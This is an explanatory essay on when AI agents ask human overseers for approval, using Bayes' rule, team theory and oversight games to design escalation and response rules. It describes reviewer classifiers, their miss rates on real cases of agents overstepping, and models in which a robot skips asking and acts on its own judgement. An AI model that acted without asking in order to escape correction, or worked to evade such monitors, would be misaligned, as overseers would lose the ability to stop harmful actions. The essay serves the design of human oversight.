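# When an AI agent asks for approval: escalation requests as signals to human overseers

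## What does an AI agent's request for approval tell the person who receives it?

An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to run commands, edit files, send messages or make purchases on someone's behalf. Most agents take most steps without consulting anyone, but stop to ask a person for approval on a few. Coding agents, which write and run software, are the most common example. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot of Codex, the coding agent that OpenAI makes and uses internally. Of 10,000 actions, 9,280 ran without review because they stayed inside a sandbox, a restricted environment where the agent can read files, edit one project folder and run local commands. Under the older setting, each of the other 720 would have interrupted the user. Under the newer setting, a second AI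 system reviewed them, approving 713 and denying 7. After four of the denials, the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped and asked the user.

The same work can produce 720 requests or 3, depending on the setting. The reviewing system objected to about one in a hundred of the actions in the set of 720, and to all of those in the set of 3. What a user can conclude from a request depends on the rule that generated it, and a user who doesn't know the rule can conclude very little.

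Agents ask selectively because human attention is scarce. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) treats it as impossible for people to approve every action once agents carry out long chains of them, and recommends choosing the points where a human decides by an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. Attention is even scarcer when one person runs several agents. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, describe two coding agents that stop at the same moment with questions for the same person. One needs to know which time zone defines a business day, and the other needs to know whether a customer can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. One agent has to wait while the person deals with the other's question.

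The *overseer*, or reviewer, is the person or system that receives the agent's requests and can approve, inspect or stop an action. An *escalation rule* determines whether the agent acts or asks, based on what it observes. A *response rule* determines whether the overseer approves, inspects or stops the action, based on the request and whatever else the overseer knows. *Silence* means that the agent acted without asking.

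*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a simple escalation rule in which the agent asks for approval if its estimated probability of success is below a threshold, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost exceeds a set budget. The overseer can usually check irreversibility and cost without help, but can learn the agent's confidence only from the agent. If the request does not show which condition applied, the overseer is left unsure whether the agent has doubts or has merely reached a spending limit.

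### The choice to play or ask

Overman and Bayati (2025), in *The Oversight Game*, reduce the exchange to two choices on each side. An existing AI system proposes an action. The agent then either *plays*, meaning that it acts alone, or *asks*. At the same moment the human either *trusts* or *oversees*. The action that follows depends on the pair of choices:

| | Human trusts | Human oversees |
|---|---|---|
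| **Agent plays** | The proposed action runs | The proposed action runs |
| **Agent asks** | The proposed action runs | The human can keep the action, replace it or shut the agent down |

The two cells in the top row are identical because the human cannot override the agent when it plays. Overman and Bayati built the model this way to represent settings where forced intervention takes too many resources or is not feasible, and to isolate what would lead an agent to defer voluntarily. Users of commercial coding agents have more control, since they can interrupt a task partway through and forbid some commands outright. In the model, the human and the agent choose simultaneously, which reflects that people cannot watch every decision as it happens. Choosing "oversee" is therefore more like being ready to step in than replying to a request, and it changes the action only when the agent has asked.

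Overman and Bayati prove a theorem about when an agent's gain from acting alone cannot harm the human. In their model, both players see the same situation, so a request helps them coordinate but reveals little. *A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) keeps the four-way interface, but only the agent knows how good its proposed action is, and only the human knows what she wants.

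In Tong's software example, a chief executive with no technical background supervises a coding agent. The agent proposes to rewrite the login module, but while reading the code it finds a hidden timing fault that the rewrite would expose, causing occasional login failures under heavy traffic. The executive can't see the fault, and the agent doesn't know whether she values reliability over speed. The agent can convey some of what it knows by asking for approval, and it learns something about her preferences from her response. In Tong's model, the agent doesn't see her choice when it "plays", or acts without asking, so an agent that never asks learns nothing about her preferences from how she would have responded. She sees afterwards whether the agent played or asked, and revises her beliefs in either case.

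### How far a request should move the overseer's estimate

The tool for that revision is Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability when new evidence arrives. For a request it reads:

P(harm | ask) = P(ask | harm) × P(harm) / [P(ask | harm) × P(harm) + P(ask | no harm) × P(no harm)]

Suppose that one proposed action in 100 is harmful, and that the agent asks for approval on 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 actions, 100 are harmful, and the agent asks about 80 of them. It also asks about 495 of the 9,900 harmless ones. The overseer therefore receives 575 requests, of which 80 concern harmful actions. An action that the agent asks about has about a 14% chance of being harmful, compared with 1% for proposed actions overall.

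That is a large change, but six in seven requests still concern harmless actions. A high approval rate therefore does not by itself show that reviewers ignore what they are asked. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), for example, reports a 97% approval rate for permission prompts.

An agent's decision not to ask is also evidence about the risk of its action. The agent acts without asking 9,425 times, and 20 of those actions are harmful, so the probability of harm when it doesn't ask is about 0.2%, roughly one-fifth the rate for all actions. Those 20 still make up 20% of all harmful actions, and where the overseer cannot override an action the agent takes without asking, the harm has already happened by the time anyone looks.

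If the agent asked every time, a request would carry no information. 10,000 requests would include 100 harmful actions, so the probability of harm would stay at 1%. The same is true if the agent asks at random on half of its actions. The effect of a request on the probability depends on how often the agent asks about harmful actions relative to harmless ones, here 80% to 5%, or 16 to 1. If the agent starts asking about 40% of harmless actions and still asks about 80% of harmful ones, a request raises the probability only to about 2%.

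Current models look more like the nervous agent. *DelegationBench* (Pochampally, 2026) gave ten models short scenarios with one proposed action each and compared their choices with the majority view of three human annotators. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which had the highest agreement with the annotators, acted in 20.2% of the cases where they would have held back, so it caught about 80%, as in the example. But it also held back in 29.0% of the cases where they would have acted. If one action in 100 were harmful, a request from an agent with those rates would raise the overseer's estimate of the chance of harm from 1% to 2.7%. The comparison is loose because the annotators judged whether the agent should go ahead, not whether harm would follow, and because holding back in this benchmark includes refusing and asking for a missing fact. Even so, the false-alarm rate is nearly six times the 5% in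 the example, which accounts for almost all of the lost information.

This arithmetic assumes that the overseer knows the escalation rule at least roughly. But a handover can change people's judgement whether or not they know the reason for it. There is evidence of this in studies of selective prediction, where an AI system withholds its prediction on some cases and leaves them to a person. *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction* (2021) found, with wildlife conservation data, that people judged more accurately when they learned that the system had deferred but did not see its prediction. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) found that when clinicians were told that the AI had abstained, they made significantly more false-negative errors, meaning that they missed more cases that called for a positive finding. Perhaps they took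 the abstention as a hint that there was nothing to find.

### Where the request comes from

Some escalation rules sit outside the agent. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), which proposes a design for software made of cooperating agents, lists three origins of human review: checkpoints that the designers fix in advance, requests that an agent makes when it is uncertain, and reviews that a separate supervising component starts. Commercial coding agents have a similar division, in which the separate component is a classifier that sorts actions into safe and risky.

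Fixed permission lists are the simplest source of approval requests. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, users write rules that allow, deny or require a prompt for particular commands. According to Anthropic's documentation, the surrounding program enforces these rules regardless of what the model concludes. OpenAI's Codex similarly asks at the boundary of its sandbox, by default before editing files outside the project folder or using the network, according to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*. Such a prompt shows that someone considered this type of action worth checking. Once the overseer has read the command, the prompt adds no information, because the program would have asked whether or not the command was harmful. Some triggers have little to do with danger. For example, Claude Code always prompts for commands longer than 10,000 characters because its checker cannot analyse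 them. The absence of a prompt is also weak evidence. In the Codex snapshot, it shows only that an action stayed inside the sandbox, and Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model could misbehave there without their reviewing system seeing it.

A person learns more from a request that follows a classifier's objections. In Claude Code's "auto mode", according to Anthropic's guide to permission modes, the program applies the fixed rules first, allows read-only actions and most edits in the working folder, and sends nearly everything else to a second model, the classifier. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and can try another way. The program resumes prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Requests that get through this kind of filter are fairly rare. Cursor, which makes another coding agent with a classifier, reports at least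 one interruption in about 7% of chats.

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that the classifier in an early version blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had overstepped. At those rates, a blocked action would have a 68% chance of being harmful if one action in 100 were harmful, and about a one in six chance if one in 1,000 were. These chances are rough estimates, because the miss rate is based on only 52 cases and the two error rates come from different samples.

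The classifier also has less information than the agent. It receives only the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic's engineers removed the agent's own explanations, so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to allow a bad action, and the contents of files and web pages, which might contain hostile instructions. The classifier would therefore never receive information about the timing fault in Tong's example, which the agent found by reading code. A block reflects a mismatch between a command and what the user authorised, so it does not show that the agent had doubts.

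A request can pass on what the agent has found out only if the agent itself chose to make it. Such requests are seldom about danger. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used Claude to sort the reasons Claude Code stopped on its own in a sample of 500,000 completed turns. In 35% of cases it stopped to offer the user a choice between approaches, and in 11% to get approval or confirmation before acting. Vague instructions, missing credentials and a need for test results made up much of the rest. In Pochampally's examples, an agent that asks "May I permanently delete this file?" is seeking permission, while one that asks which of two identically named reports the user means is seeking a fact. An overseer who hears the second question should think it more likely that the instruction was ambiguous, but has little reason to think harm more likely.

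The same calculation applies to requests for facts. In the model of Wang and colleagues, an agent can search old records for a missing detail before it asks. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the records contain the detail, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if they do. After two failed searches, the chance that the records contain it drops to 20%. If an agent always searches twice before asking, the overseer can therefore infer from its question that she is probably the only source of the answer. But Wang and colleagues also show that an agent with other work to do can do better by asking early, since the human can answer while the work continues. The overseer can't infer anything from that agent's question about whether the records contain the detail.

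If an agent chooses when to ask, the meaning of its silence also depends on its instructions. According to Anthropic's guide, auto mode nudges Claude to keep working without stopping for clarifying questions. Suppose an instruction like that halved the rate of asking on harmful actions in the earlier example, from 80% to 40%, and cut the rate on harmless ones from 5% to 1%. The chance that an action is harmful would then rise from 14% to 29% when the agent asks, and from 0.2% to 0.6% when it doesn't. The overseer would have reason to examine each request more closely and to trust silence less.

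## What does team theory say about designing an escalation rule?

Team theory studies decision makers who share one goal but hold different information. The economist Jacob Marschak formulated the problem in the 1950s, and he and Roy Radner developed the theory over the next two decades. They wrote mostly about firms, but the theory also applies to software. In *Allocation of Resources in a Team*, Groves and Radner (1972) picture each manager as a computer with limited capacity for communication, which an engineer programs in advance to get the best performance from the whole system. The developer of an AI agent has a similar task, except that one team member is a person, whom the developer can instruct but not program.

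A *team problem* starts with a state s, which covers everything relevant that the members don't control, such as whether a proposed action is harmful. The members agree on how probable each state is. The agent observes x and the overseer observes y, and each observation reveals part of the state. The escalation rule α turns x into m, which is either a request or silence. The response rule β turns m and y into a response r, which takes effect only if the agent has asked. Both members receive the same payoff u, and each request costs the team an amount c in time and attention. The designer looks for the pair of rules that maximises

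E[u(s, m, r)] − c × P(m = ask), where m = α(x) and r = β(m, y).

E[...] is the average over all states, weighted by their probabilities. The pair with the highest value is the *team optimum*. The designer chooses this pair before anyone has observed anything, so each candidate pair is a plan that covers every case.

In *Incentives in Teams* (Groves, 1973), team members also have rules for what to observe. A coding agent's plan, for example, might specify how many tests to run before deciding whether to ask. Team theory's assumption that all members share the same payoff is a strong one. *Incentives in Teams* is about what happens without it, when a manager may gain by sending false information to head office.

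The theory also measures the value of communication as the team's best expected payoff with a given kind of message minus its best expected payoff with none. Groves and Radner calculate this for a resource manager who divides a scarce input among many enterprises. Each enterprise manager knows two numbers about local production conditions. In one scheme, the enterprise managers report both numbers to the resource manager. In another, the resource manager announces a price and each enterprise replies with the quantity it would demand. The two schemes do equally well because that quantity contains all the information about the enterprise that bears on the allocation. The proof depends on quadratic production functions, but the result gives a reason to limit an agent's request to the information that bears on the overseer's decision, rather than include the agent's full record.

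### Why the two rules have to be chosen together

Suppose that the agent in the earlier example sees a warning sign on 80% of harmful actions and 5% of harmless ones, and that one action in 100 is harmful. A harmful action that goes ahead costs $1,000. A request costs $5 because it interrupts the overseer, who can either approve the action unread or spend another $20 inspecting it. Inspection always reveals whether the action is harmful, and she stops it if so. These invented figures give the following total costs for 10,000 actions:

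| | Overseer approves unread | Overseer inspects each request |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent never asks** | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| **Agent asks when it sees a warning** | $102,875 | $34,375 |

The agent's best rule for when to ask depends on how the overseer responds. Asking saves the team $65,625 if she inspects, but wastes $2,875 on interruptions if she approves everything. Her best response also depends on when the agent asks. When the agent asks because of a warning, the chance of harm is 14%, so a $20 inspection prevents an expected loss of about $139. If the agent asked about every action, the chance would be 1% and the same inspection would prevent an expected loss of only $10.

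A pair of rules is a *person-by-person optimum* if neither member can improve the result by changing only their own rule. In lecture slides on stochastic teams, Yüksel gives the formal condition. For two members, with J as the expected cost, it is

J(α\*, β\*) ≤ J(α, β\*) for every α, and J(α\*, β\*) ≤ J(α\*, β) for every β.

Every team optimum meets this condition, but a pair can meet it and still be poor. In the table, "never ask, approve unread" is such a pair. If only the agent changes, the cost rises to $102,875, and if only the overseer changes, the cost stays the same because she receives no requests to inspect. The team therefore stays at $100,000, although another pair would cost about a third as much.

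The overseer could escape this trap without losing anything by promising to inspect, after which the agent would gain by asking. But a procedure that improves one rule at a time, and accepts only changes that bring an immediate gain, would never make that first change. Accidental requests can make matters worse. If the agent sometimes asks at random by mistake, each request has a 1% chance of concerning a harmful action. The overseer is then right to ignore requests, since the burden of inspecting one is twice the harm it prevents on average. She would learn from experience that requests are worthless, which is true under that escalation rule.

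### When improving one rule at a time is enough

Radner proved in 1962 that some teams cannot get stuck in this way. Ho and Chu (1972), in *Team Decision Theory and Information Structures in Optimal Control Problems*, restate his result for a *static* team, in which no member's action affects what another member observes. The members choose numerical actions u to minimise

J = E[½uᵀQu + uᵀSξ + uᵀc].

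Here ξ stands for the uncertain facts about the world, which follow a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, and each member observes a linear function of them. The matrices Q and S and the vector c determine the cost. Because Q is positive definite, the cost function is bowl-shaped with a single minimum, so if no member can lower the cost by changing only their own rule, the team's rules are already optimal. Ho and Chu show that the best rules are also linear, so each member multiplies the observation by a fixed matrix and adds a constant.

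In a small example, two team members each see one of two independent quantities, x₁ and x₂, which average zero. They want their actions, u₁ and u₂, to add up to x₁ + x₂, but they also want to keep each action small, so they minimise the average of (u₁ + u₂ − x₁ − x₂)² + u₁² + u₂². The first member can't see x₂ and can only plan around the second member's average action. The best reply is to set u₁ to half of x₁, minus half of that average. The second member reasons likewise. The two replies are consistent only if both average actions are zero, so each member's action is half the quantity they observe. If the members take turns switching to their best reply, they converge on these rules whatever rules they start with.

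Escalation breaks the theorem's conditions in two ways. Asking is a yes-or-no choice, so the team's expected loss isn't a smooth convex function. The team also isn't static, because the agent's choice changes what the overseer knows. Ho and Chu explain that this second feature causes trouble because the evidence a later member receives depends on the earlier member's rule, which is itself part of the solution the designer is looking for.

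They also show that the trouble disappears when the information structure is *partially nested*, meaning that every member knows everything known to those whose actions affect that member's information. A later member can then use the agreed rule to work out what an earlier one did, so seeing the action adds nothing and the problem reduces to a static one. For example, an overseer who had read every file the agent had read and noticed the same warnings could predict each request and would learn nothing from it. A request is informative only because the overseer lacks some of what the agent knows, and this gap also puts the design problem outside Radner's theorem.

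### Witsenhausen's counterexample

Replacing the yes-or-no choice with smoother actions doesn't remove the trap, as the control theorist Hans Witsenhausen showed in 1968. *Review of the Witsenhausen Problem* (Ho, 2008) describes his example, which has two decisions. The first member sees the exact value of a number x, drawn from a bell curve with mean zero and standard deviation 5, and can shift it by any amount u₁. The second member sees the shifted number with added noise, which has a standard deviation of 1, and has to guess the shifted number. The team's penalty is 0.04 × u₁² plus the square of the guess's error.

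The cost is quadratic and the variables are Gaussian, as in Radner's theorem, but the first member's action affects what the second one sees. The best pair of linear rules has a cost of 0.96. Under these rules, the first member shrinks x by about 4%, and the second scales the noisy reading down by the same proportion. Ho notes that this pair is a person-by-person optimum: if either member keeps the linear rule, the other's best reply is also linear.

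Witsenhausen found a much better pair of rules. The first member moves every positive number to +5 and every negative number to −5, so the second only has to work out which of the two it is. The two values are ten standard deviations of the noise apart, so the second is hardly ever wrong. The total cost falls to 0.4042, nearly all of which is the first member's cost of moving the number. The first member is using the action as a message, and this lowers the total cost only because the second knows the code. If the second member kept the linear rule, the error would still add nearly 1 to the cost of moving the number.

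*Teams, signaling, and information theory* (Ho, Kastner and Wong, 1978) connected team problems of this kind with signalling in markets and with Shannon's mathematical theory of communication. Even so, researchers spent more than 30 years finding better numerical solutions to Witsenhausen's problem, and in 2008 Ho still knew of no analytical method for deriving the best first-stage rule. Başar's *Variations on the Theme of the Witsenhausen Counterexample* keeps the same pattern of who knows what but changes the objective, and finds cases where linear rules are optimal even though signalling is possible. A designer therefore can't tell from that pattern alone whether a linear rule will be good enough.

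### A coordinator who chooses both rules

To avoid getting stuck, a designer can search over pairs of rules. *Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (Nayyar, Mahajan and Teneketzis, 2012) gives a systematic way to do this, the common-information method. The method uses an imaginary coordinator who knows only the information that all members share. In the running example, this is the base rate of harm, how often warnings appear, the costs, and whether the agent has asked.

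The coordinator can't see the warning sign, and so can't decide whether the agent should ask in a particular case. Instead, the coordinator gives the agent a *prescription*, which specifies what to do for each thing the agent might see privately. With one warning sign and two choices, there are four possible prescriptions. For each, the coordinator uses Bayes' rule to work out what a request would mean, and then finds the overseer's best response:

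| Prescription for the agent | Chance of harm after a request | Best response | Cost per 10,000 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never ask | No requests | Either | $100,000 |
| Ask if there is a warning | 14% | Inspect | $34,375 |
| Ask if there is no warning | 0.2% | Approve unread | $147,125 |
| Always ask | 1% | Approve unread | $150,000 |

The coordinator picks the second row. "Never ask" no longer looks stable, because the coordinator can change both rules at once and so compares it with asking *and* inspecting. The team doesn't need a real coordinator, since each member already has all the coordinator's information and can do the same calculation, provided they agree in advance on how to break ties.

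Over a series of decisions, the coordinator also maintains a belief, which *Online Planning for Decentralized Stochastic Control with Partial History Sharing* (2019) defines as a probability distribution over the state of the world and each member's private memory, given everything that is common knowledge so far. After each step, the coordinator updates this belief with the new shared information. The coordinator needs only the updated belief to choose the next prescriptions, so dynamic programming can find the best plan by working backwards from the last step.

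Suppose, for example, that either every action in a project is harmful or none is, and that warnings appear independently from one action to the next. If the agent asks whenever it sees a warning, one action without a request reduces the chance that the project is harmful from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 470, and a second reduces it to about 1 in 2,200. The coordinator might therefore have the overseer inspect a request at the start of a project but treat an isolated request differently after a long run of actions without one.

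Nayyar and colleagues report that this approach can yield results about the form of optimal rules that the person-by-person approach cannot. Large problems are still hard to solve. An agent that can distinguish 20 situations has more than a million possible ask-or-act prescriptions at each step. According to *Sufficient Statistics for Team Decision Problems*, Tsitsiklis and Athans proved that the general team problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. Like the earlier arithmetic, the approach also assumes that the overseer knows the agent's rule.

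### Reporting only the exceptions

Because communication takes time and effort, much of team theory concerns which information members should leave unreported. Marschak and Radner's 1972 book, *Economic Theory of Teams*, considers teams whose members report only exceptional observations, and teams that call a conference in an emergency. Both arrangements reduce communication in ordinary times. A report passes information in one direction, whereas a conference pools what everyone knows. A conference would suit Tong's coding agent and chief executive, since each knows something the other needs.

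What counts as exceptional depends on what the receiver will do with the report. Suppose the agent in the running example can estimate the probability that each action is harmful. If the overseer inspects every request, asking costs the team $25 and prevents a $1,000 loss when the action is harmful, so the agent should ask whenever the probability of harm exceeds 2.5%. If the overseer is busy and each inspection costs $45, the threshold rises to 5%. If the overseer approves everything without reading it, the agent should never ask, however probable the harm. Even a very rare observation isn't worth reporting if it has no bearing on harm.

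In a model by Mosenhauer, a firm may also want to manage by exception because its manager overreacts to unusual events. It does this by controlling the information the manager receives. The best escalation rule for an overseer with a known bias may therefore differ from the best rule for one who updates correctly.

Engineers face the same choice with battery-powered sensors, because each transmission uses energy. In 1996 Rago, Willett and Bar-Shalom introduced *censoring* sensors, which transmit only some of their observations to a central detector. Their rule uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of an observation if a target is present divided by its probability if there is none. *Quickest Change Detection with a Censoring Sensor in the Minimax Setting* (2014) recounts their main result, that under several measures of detection performance the sensor should withhold observations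 whose likelihood ratios fall within a single interval. It transmits those with very high or very low ratios. The ones in between are the weakest evidence of whether a target is present. The designer then has to find only the two ends of the interval, usually by numerical search.

This differs from the usual picture of escalation, because such a sensor may also report strong evidence that all is well. An agent that reports only danger has a silent interval that starts at zero. *Fusing Censored Dependent Data for Distributed Detection* (2015) limits how often sensors transmit, but only under normal conditions, since these are far more common than targets. The equivalent for an agent is a limit on requests about harmless actions. The paper assumes the single silent interval for sensors whose observations depend on one another, so designers should be careful about applying the 1996 result to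 several agents that work on the same code and may all miss the same fault.

In *remote estimation*, a sensor tracks a changing quantity and sends messages to a distant estimator, with a penalty for each message. Lipsa and Martins published an influential solution in 2011. *Fundamental limits of remote estimation of autoregressive Markov processes under communication constraints* (2015) summarises this line of work as showing that the best sensor transmits when the estimator's error exceeds a threshold. The best estimator adopts the transmitted value when one arrives and otherwise projects its last estimate forward. A larger penalty per message raises the threshold but does not change the estimator's rule.

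Silence can reduce an estimator's uncertainty even when it leaves the best guess unchanged. Suppose the error follows a bell curve with mean zero and variance 1, and the sensor transmits if the error is above 1 or below −1. Silence doesn't change the best guess, because errors in the two directions are equally likely, but it cuts the variance to about 0.29. If the sensor reported only errors above 1, silence would also be a reason to lower the guess, by about 0.29. Requests for approval are one-sided in this way. A long silence can help more than a short one. *Exploration into Optimal State Estimation with Event-triggered Communication* (2023) proves that an estimator that uses the whole silent period is at least as certain, by a standard measure, as one that uses only the most recent silent moment.

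Silence can even be more informative than a message. *Optimal Communication Scheduling and Remote Estimation over an Additive Noise Channel* (2016) considers a sensor whose messages arrive distorted. Even if the sensor can transmit at every step, its best rule is to stay silent on some values, because the receiver then knows for certain that the value lies within a known range, which can be more useful than a distorted report of the value itself. If an overseer tends to misread long technical requests, an agent that asks rarely and by a clear rule may inform her better than one that explains everything.

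These results have limits. *Channels, Remote Estimation and Queueing Systems With A Utilization-Dependent Component* (2019) reports a proof of the threshold result for a single tracked number, but calls it an open question whether threshold rules remain optimal when the sensor tracks several numbers at once. An agent may also have more than one channel, and could log moderate concerns and interrupt someone for serious ones. *On Remote Estimation with Multiple Communication Channels* (2015) reports that a comparable design, with one threshold inside another, can be suboptimal, although it is optimal under some assumptions if the team also has a side channel.

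Even with a single channel, a designer who fixes one rule and then optimises the other may miss the best pair. *Jointly Optimal Policies for Remote Estimation of Autoregressive Markov Processes* (2025) makes this criticism of an earlier study, which assumed a standard form of estimator and found the best transmission rule for it. A developer who trains an agent against a simulated reviewer runs the same risk. The agent may learn the best rule for that reviewer when a different pair of agent and reviewer rules would serve the team better.

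### From the theory to a design

A designer who follows team theory first writes down what only the agent can see, what only the overseer knows and what both know. The designer also has to measure the losses from harm, inspection and interruption in the same unit so that pairs of rules can be compared. For each candidate escalation rule, the designer then works out the chance of harm after a request, finds the overseer's best response and adds up the total loss, including the harm that follows silence. If there are too many rules to list, the designer can improve one rule at a time from several starting points, including at least one where the overseer inspects requests. Finally, the overseer has to learn the chosen rule, because her response is right only for requests that follow it.

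The calculation may also show that asking isn't worth the cost. In the earlier variant where the agent requests approval for 40% of harmless actions, the chance of harm after a request is just under 2%, so a $20 inspection prevents an expected loss of only $19.80. The overseer should therefore approve such requests without inspecting them, and the agent should not ask. If the rates that Pochampally measured for Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite applied to harm, asking and inspecting would cost about $94,000 per 10,000 actions, only 6% less than never asking. No response rule would help much, so the designer would do better to look for a more reliable warning sign.

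People don't easily find such designs by intuition. In *Descriptive Aspects of Team Theory* (1974), sixty business and government executives recommended an information system for a hypothetical sugar plantation, including who should observe what, who should pass it on and how to use it. Few made any calculations, and only 10% recommended the team optimum. This was a single exercise on paper, so the 10% figure is a poor guide to how designers with software and real data would do, but the errors are relevant to escalation.

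Some executives designed systems in which a decision centre relied on information it never received. An overseer makes the same mistake if she takes silence as a sign of safety when nobody has told the agent to report the danger she has in mind. Other executives paid for information that cost more than it was worth, or that nobody used. A team does the same when its agent sends requests to an overseer who approves them all without reading them.

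## What is the best pair of rules when only the agent can see the danger?

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models a robot that can act, switch itself off, or announce its plan and wait while a human decides whether to switch it off. If the robot has the same goals as the human, and she is rational and knows what the action is worth to her, waiting is at least as good as acting or switching itself off, because she stops only plans that would leave her worse off.

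Tong's oversight game keeps the shared goal but takes away some of the human's knowledge. In its main example, a warehouse robot proposes to fetch a load at high speed. The robot has inspected the shelf and knows whether the retrieval is hazardous. The operator can't judge this from her dashboard. The robot, for its part, doesn't know whether she minds the hazard. The retrieval is worth the following to the team:

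| | Safe (70%) | Hazardous (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator minds the hazard** | +430 | −840 |
| **Operator doesn't mind** | Zero or more | Zero or more |

The operator and the robot both know these payoffs and the 30% chance of a hazard, which Tong calls q. Suppose also that the robot puts the probability that the operator minds, b, at 0.5, that each request lowers the team's payoff by 100, and that overseeing lowers it no further. The operator can correct the robot only by stopping the retrieval, which makes the retrieval worth zero. As in the login example, she decides whether to oversee at the same time as the robot decides whether to ask.

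### Why a myopic operator gets no warning

A *myopic overseer* judges a proposed action on her prior belief alone and ignores the fact of being asked. For an operator who minds the hazard, the average value of a retrieval is

0.7 × 430 + 0.3 × (−840) = 301 − 252 = +49.

That is above zero, so she would approve, as would an operator who doesn't mind. The robot can do the same calculation, and it concludes that a request would cost 100 and change nothing. So it doesn't ask even when it knows the retrieval is hazardous, in which case an operator who minds loses 840.

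Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot may reasonably bypass a human whose judgement is poor. They give the example of a self-driving car, which shouldn't offer an off switch to a toddler riding alone. Tong's robot bypasses the operator for a similar reason, although the operator would make the right decision if she took the request into account.

*Cursed Rationalizability* (2026), a game theory paper, precisely describes this kind of mistake. A "cursed" player may forecast what others will do quite accurately, but she neglects the link between their actions and what they know. She reasons correctly, but about a different game, in which her payoffs are averaged over the facts she doesn't know. In the warehouse, that means treating every retrieval as worth +49, whatever the robot has seen.

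Tong gives three reasons why an operator might behave this way: she may not know the robot's rule, she may not find the request credible, or the interface may not present it as evidence. Even a fully rational operator can reach the same outcome, because "never ask, approve" is a person-by-person optimum. Unlike a myopic operator, though, she would change her response if she learned that the robot had started asking only about hazards.

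Myopia is sometimes harmless. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, had already studied a human who ignores the AI's choice to defer, whom they call "unaware". In their main example, an AI assistant has some code for deleting files. It knows whether the code is of a legacy or a modern type, and only the human knows whether her operating system is old or new. Running the code has these payoffs:

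| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| **Old system** | +3 | −5 |
| **New system** | −1 | +5 |

All four combinations are equally likely, and asking does not reduce the payoff. If the assistant always asks, the human does best by stopping the code on an old system and approving it on a new one, for an average payoff of 1. Under the best pair of rules, the assistant runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, while the human responds as before. This raises the average payoff to 1.75.

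An unaware human would respond in the same way, because the code is worth −1 on average on an old system and +2 on a new one. Her prior belief alone would lead her to answer a request correctly, whereas the warehouse operator's would lead him or her to answer incorrectly.

### The best pair of rules

The team does better if the robot asks only about hazardous retrievals and an operator who minds the hazard stops the retrieval whenever the robot asks. Both know these rules, so a request raises her estimate of the chance of a hazard from 30% to 100%.

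With an operator who minds, the average value per retrieval rises from 49 to 271, because the team still earns 430 on the safe 70% and now loses only the 100 for a request on the rest. With an operator who doesn't mind, the requests are wasted, at an average cost of 30. The robot thinks the two equally likely, so the expected gain is half of 222 minus half of 30, or 96. In general,

gain = q × (b × 840 − 100).

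The gain is positive if b is above b\* = 100/840, or about 0.12. Below b\*, it is best for the robot to act without asking, even when it knows of a hazard. For example, if there is a 10% chance that the operator minds, a request prevents an expected loss of 84 but causes a loss of 100.

In the off-switch game this threshold is zero, because asking does not reduce the payoff. Freedman and Gleave (2022), in *CIRL corrigibility is fragile*, showed that the earlier result depends heavily on that assumption. When asking for feedback does reduce the payoff, the best robot will sometimes take an action of uncertain value without giving the human a chance to stop it. They argue that people would often want this, since a household robot that asked before picking up each mug would be useless. Human error, which also concerned them, raises the threshold too. If the operator mistakenly approved one in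 ten of the hazardous retrievals she meant to stop, b\* would be 0.13.

Asking more often would not help. If the robot asked about every retrieval, her estimate would stay at 30% and she would approve, so the team would lose 100 each time. If she stopped everything, the team would lose 124.5 on average compared with never asking, because she would also cancel the safe retrievals. Even if requests were free, asking about everything would gain nothing, while asking only about hazards would gain 126. Having the robot ask at random would not improve the result either. Tong proves that the gain is a convex function of the robot's probabilities of asking, so it reaches its maximum where each probability is 0 or 1.

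### The region of avoidable harm

The threshold b\* doesn't depend on q, the chance of a hazard. The robot already knows whether there is a hazard when it decides whether to ask, and under the agreed rule the operator will know too as soon as it asks. So q affects only how often this situation arises. If one retrieval in 100 were hazardous, the gain would be just 3.2 per retrieval, but the robot should still ask about the hazardous one.

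For a myopic operator, q decides everything. She is willing to stop a retrieval only if its average value to her is negative:

430 × (1 − q) − 840 × q < 0, or q > q\* = 430/1270, which is about 0.34.

Above q\*, she stops the retrieval whenever the robot asks. The robot then has a reason to ask about hazards and no reason to ask about anything else, so the pair behaves exactly as the team optimum prescribes. The two solutions differ only when b is high and q is low:

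| Chance that she minds | Chance of a hazard | With a myopic operator | Team optimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 12% | Any | Robot never asks | Robot never asks |
| Above 12% | Above 34% | Robot asks about hazards, she stops them | The same |
| Above 12% | 34% or less | Robot never asks, harm occurs | Robot asks about hazards, she stops them |

Tong calls the third case a slab of avoidable harm, after its shape on a graph of b against q. The warehouse, with q at 30%, lies just inside it. With b at 0.5, the loss from myopia grows steadily with q, the chance of hazard, from 3.2 at 1% to 96 at 30% and about 108 at just under 34%. It then drops to zero. The loss per retrieval is therefore greatest when the risk is just below the level that would worry her.

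This operator would do better if she overestimated the danger. If she believed the chance of a hazard was 35% when it was really 30%, she would stop retrievals when asked, and the team would collect the full 96.

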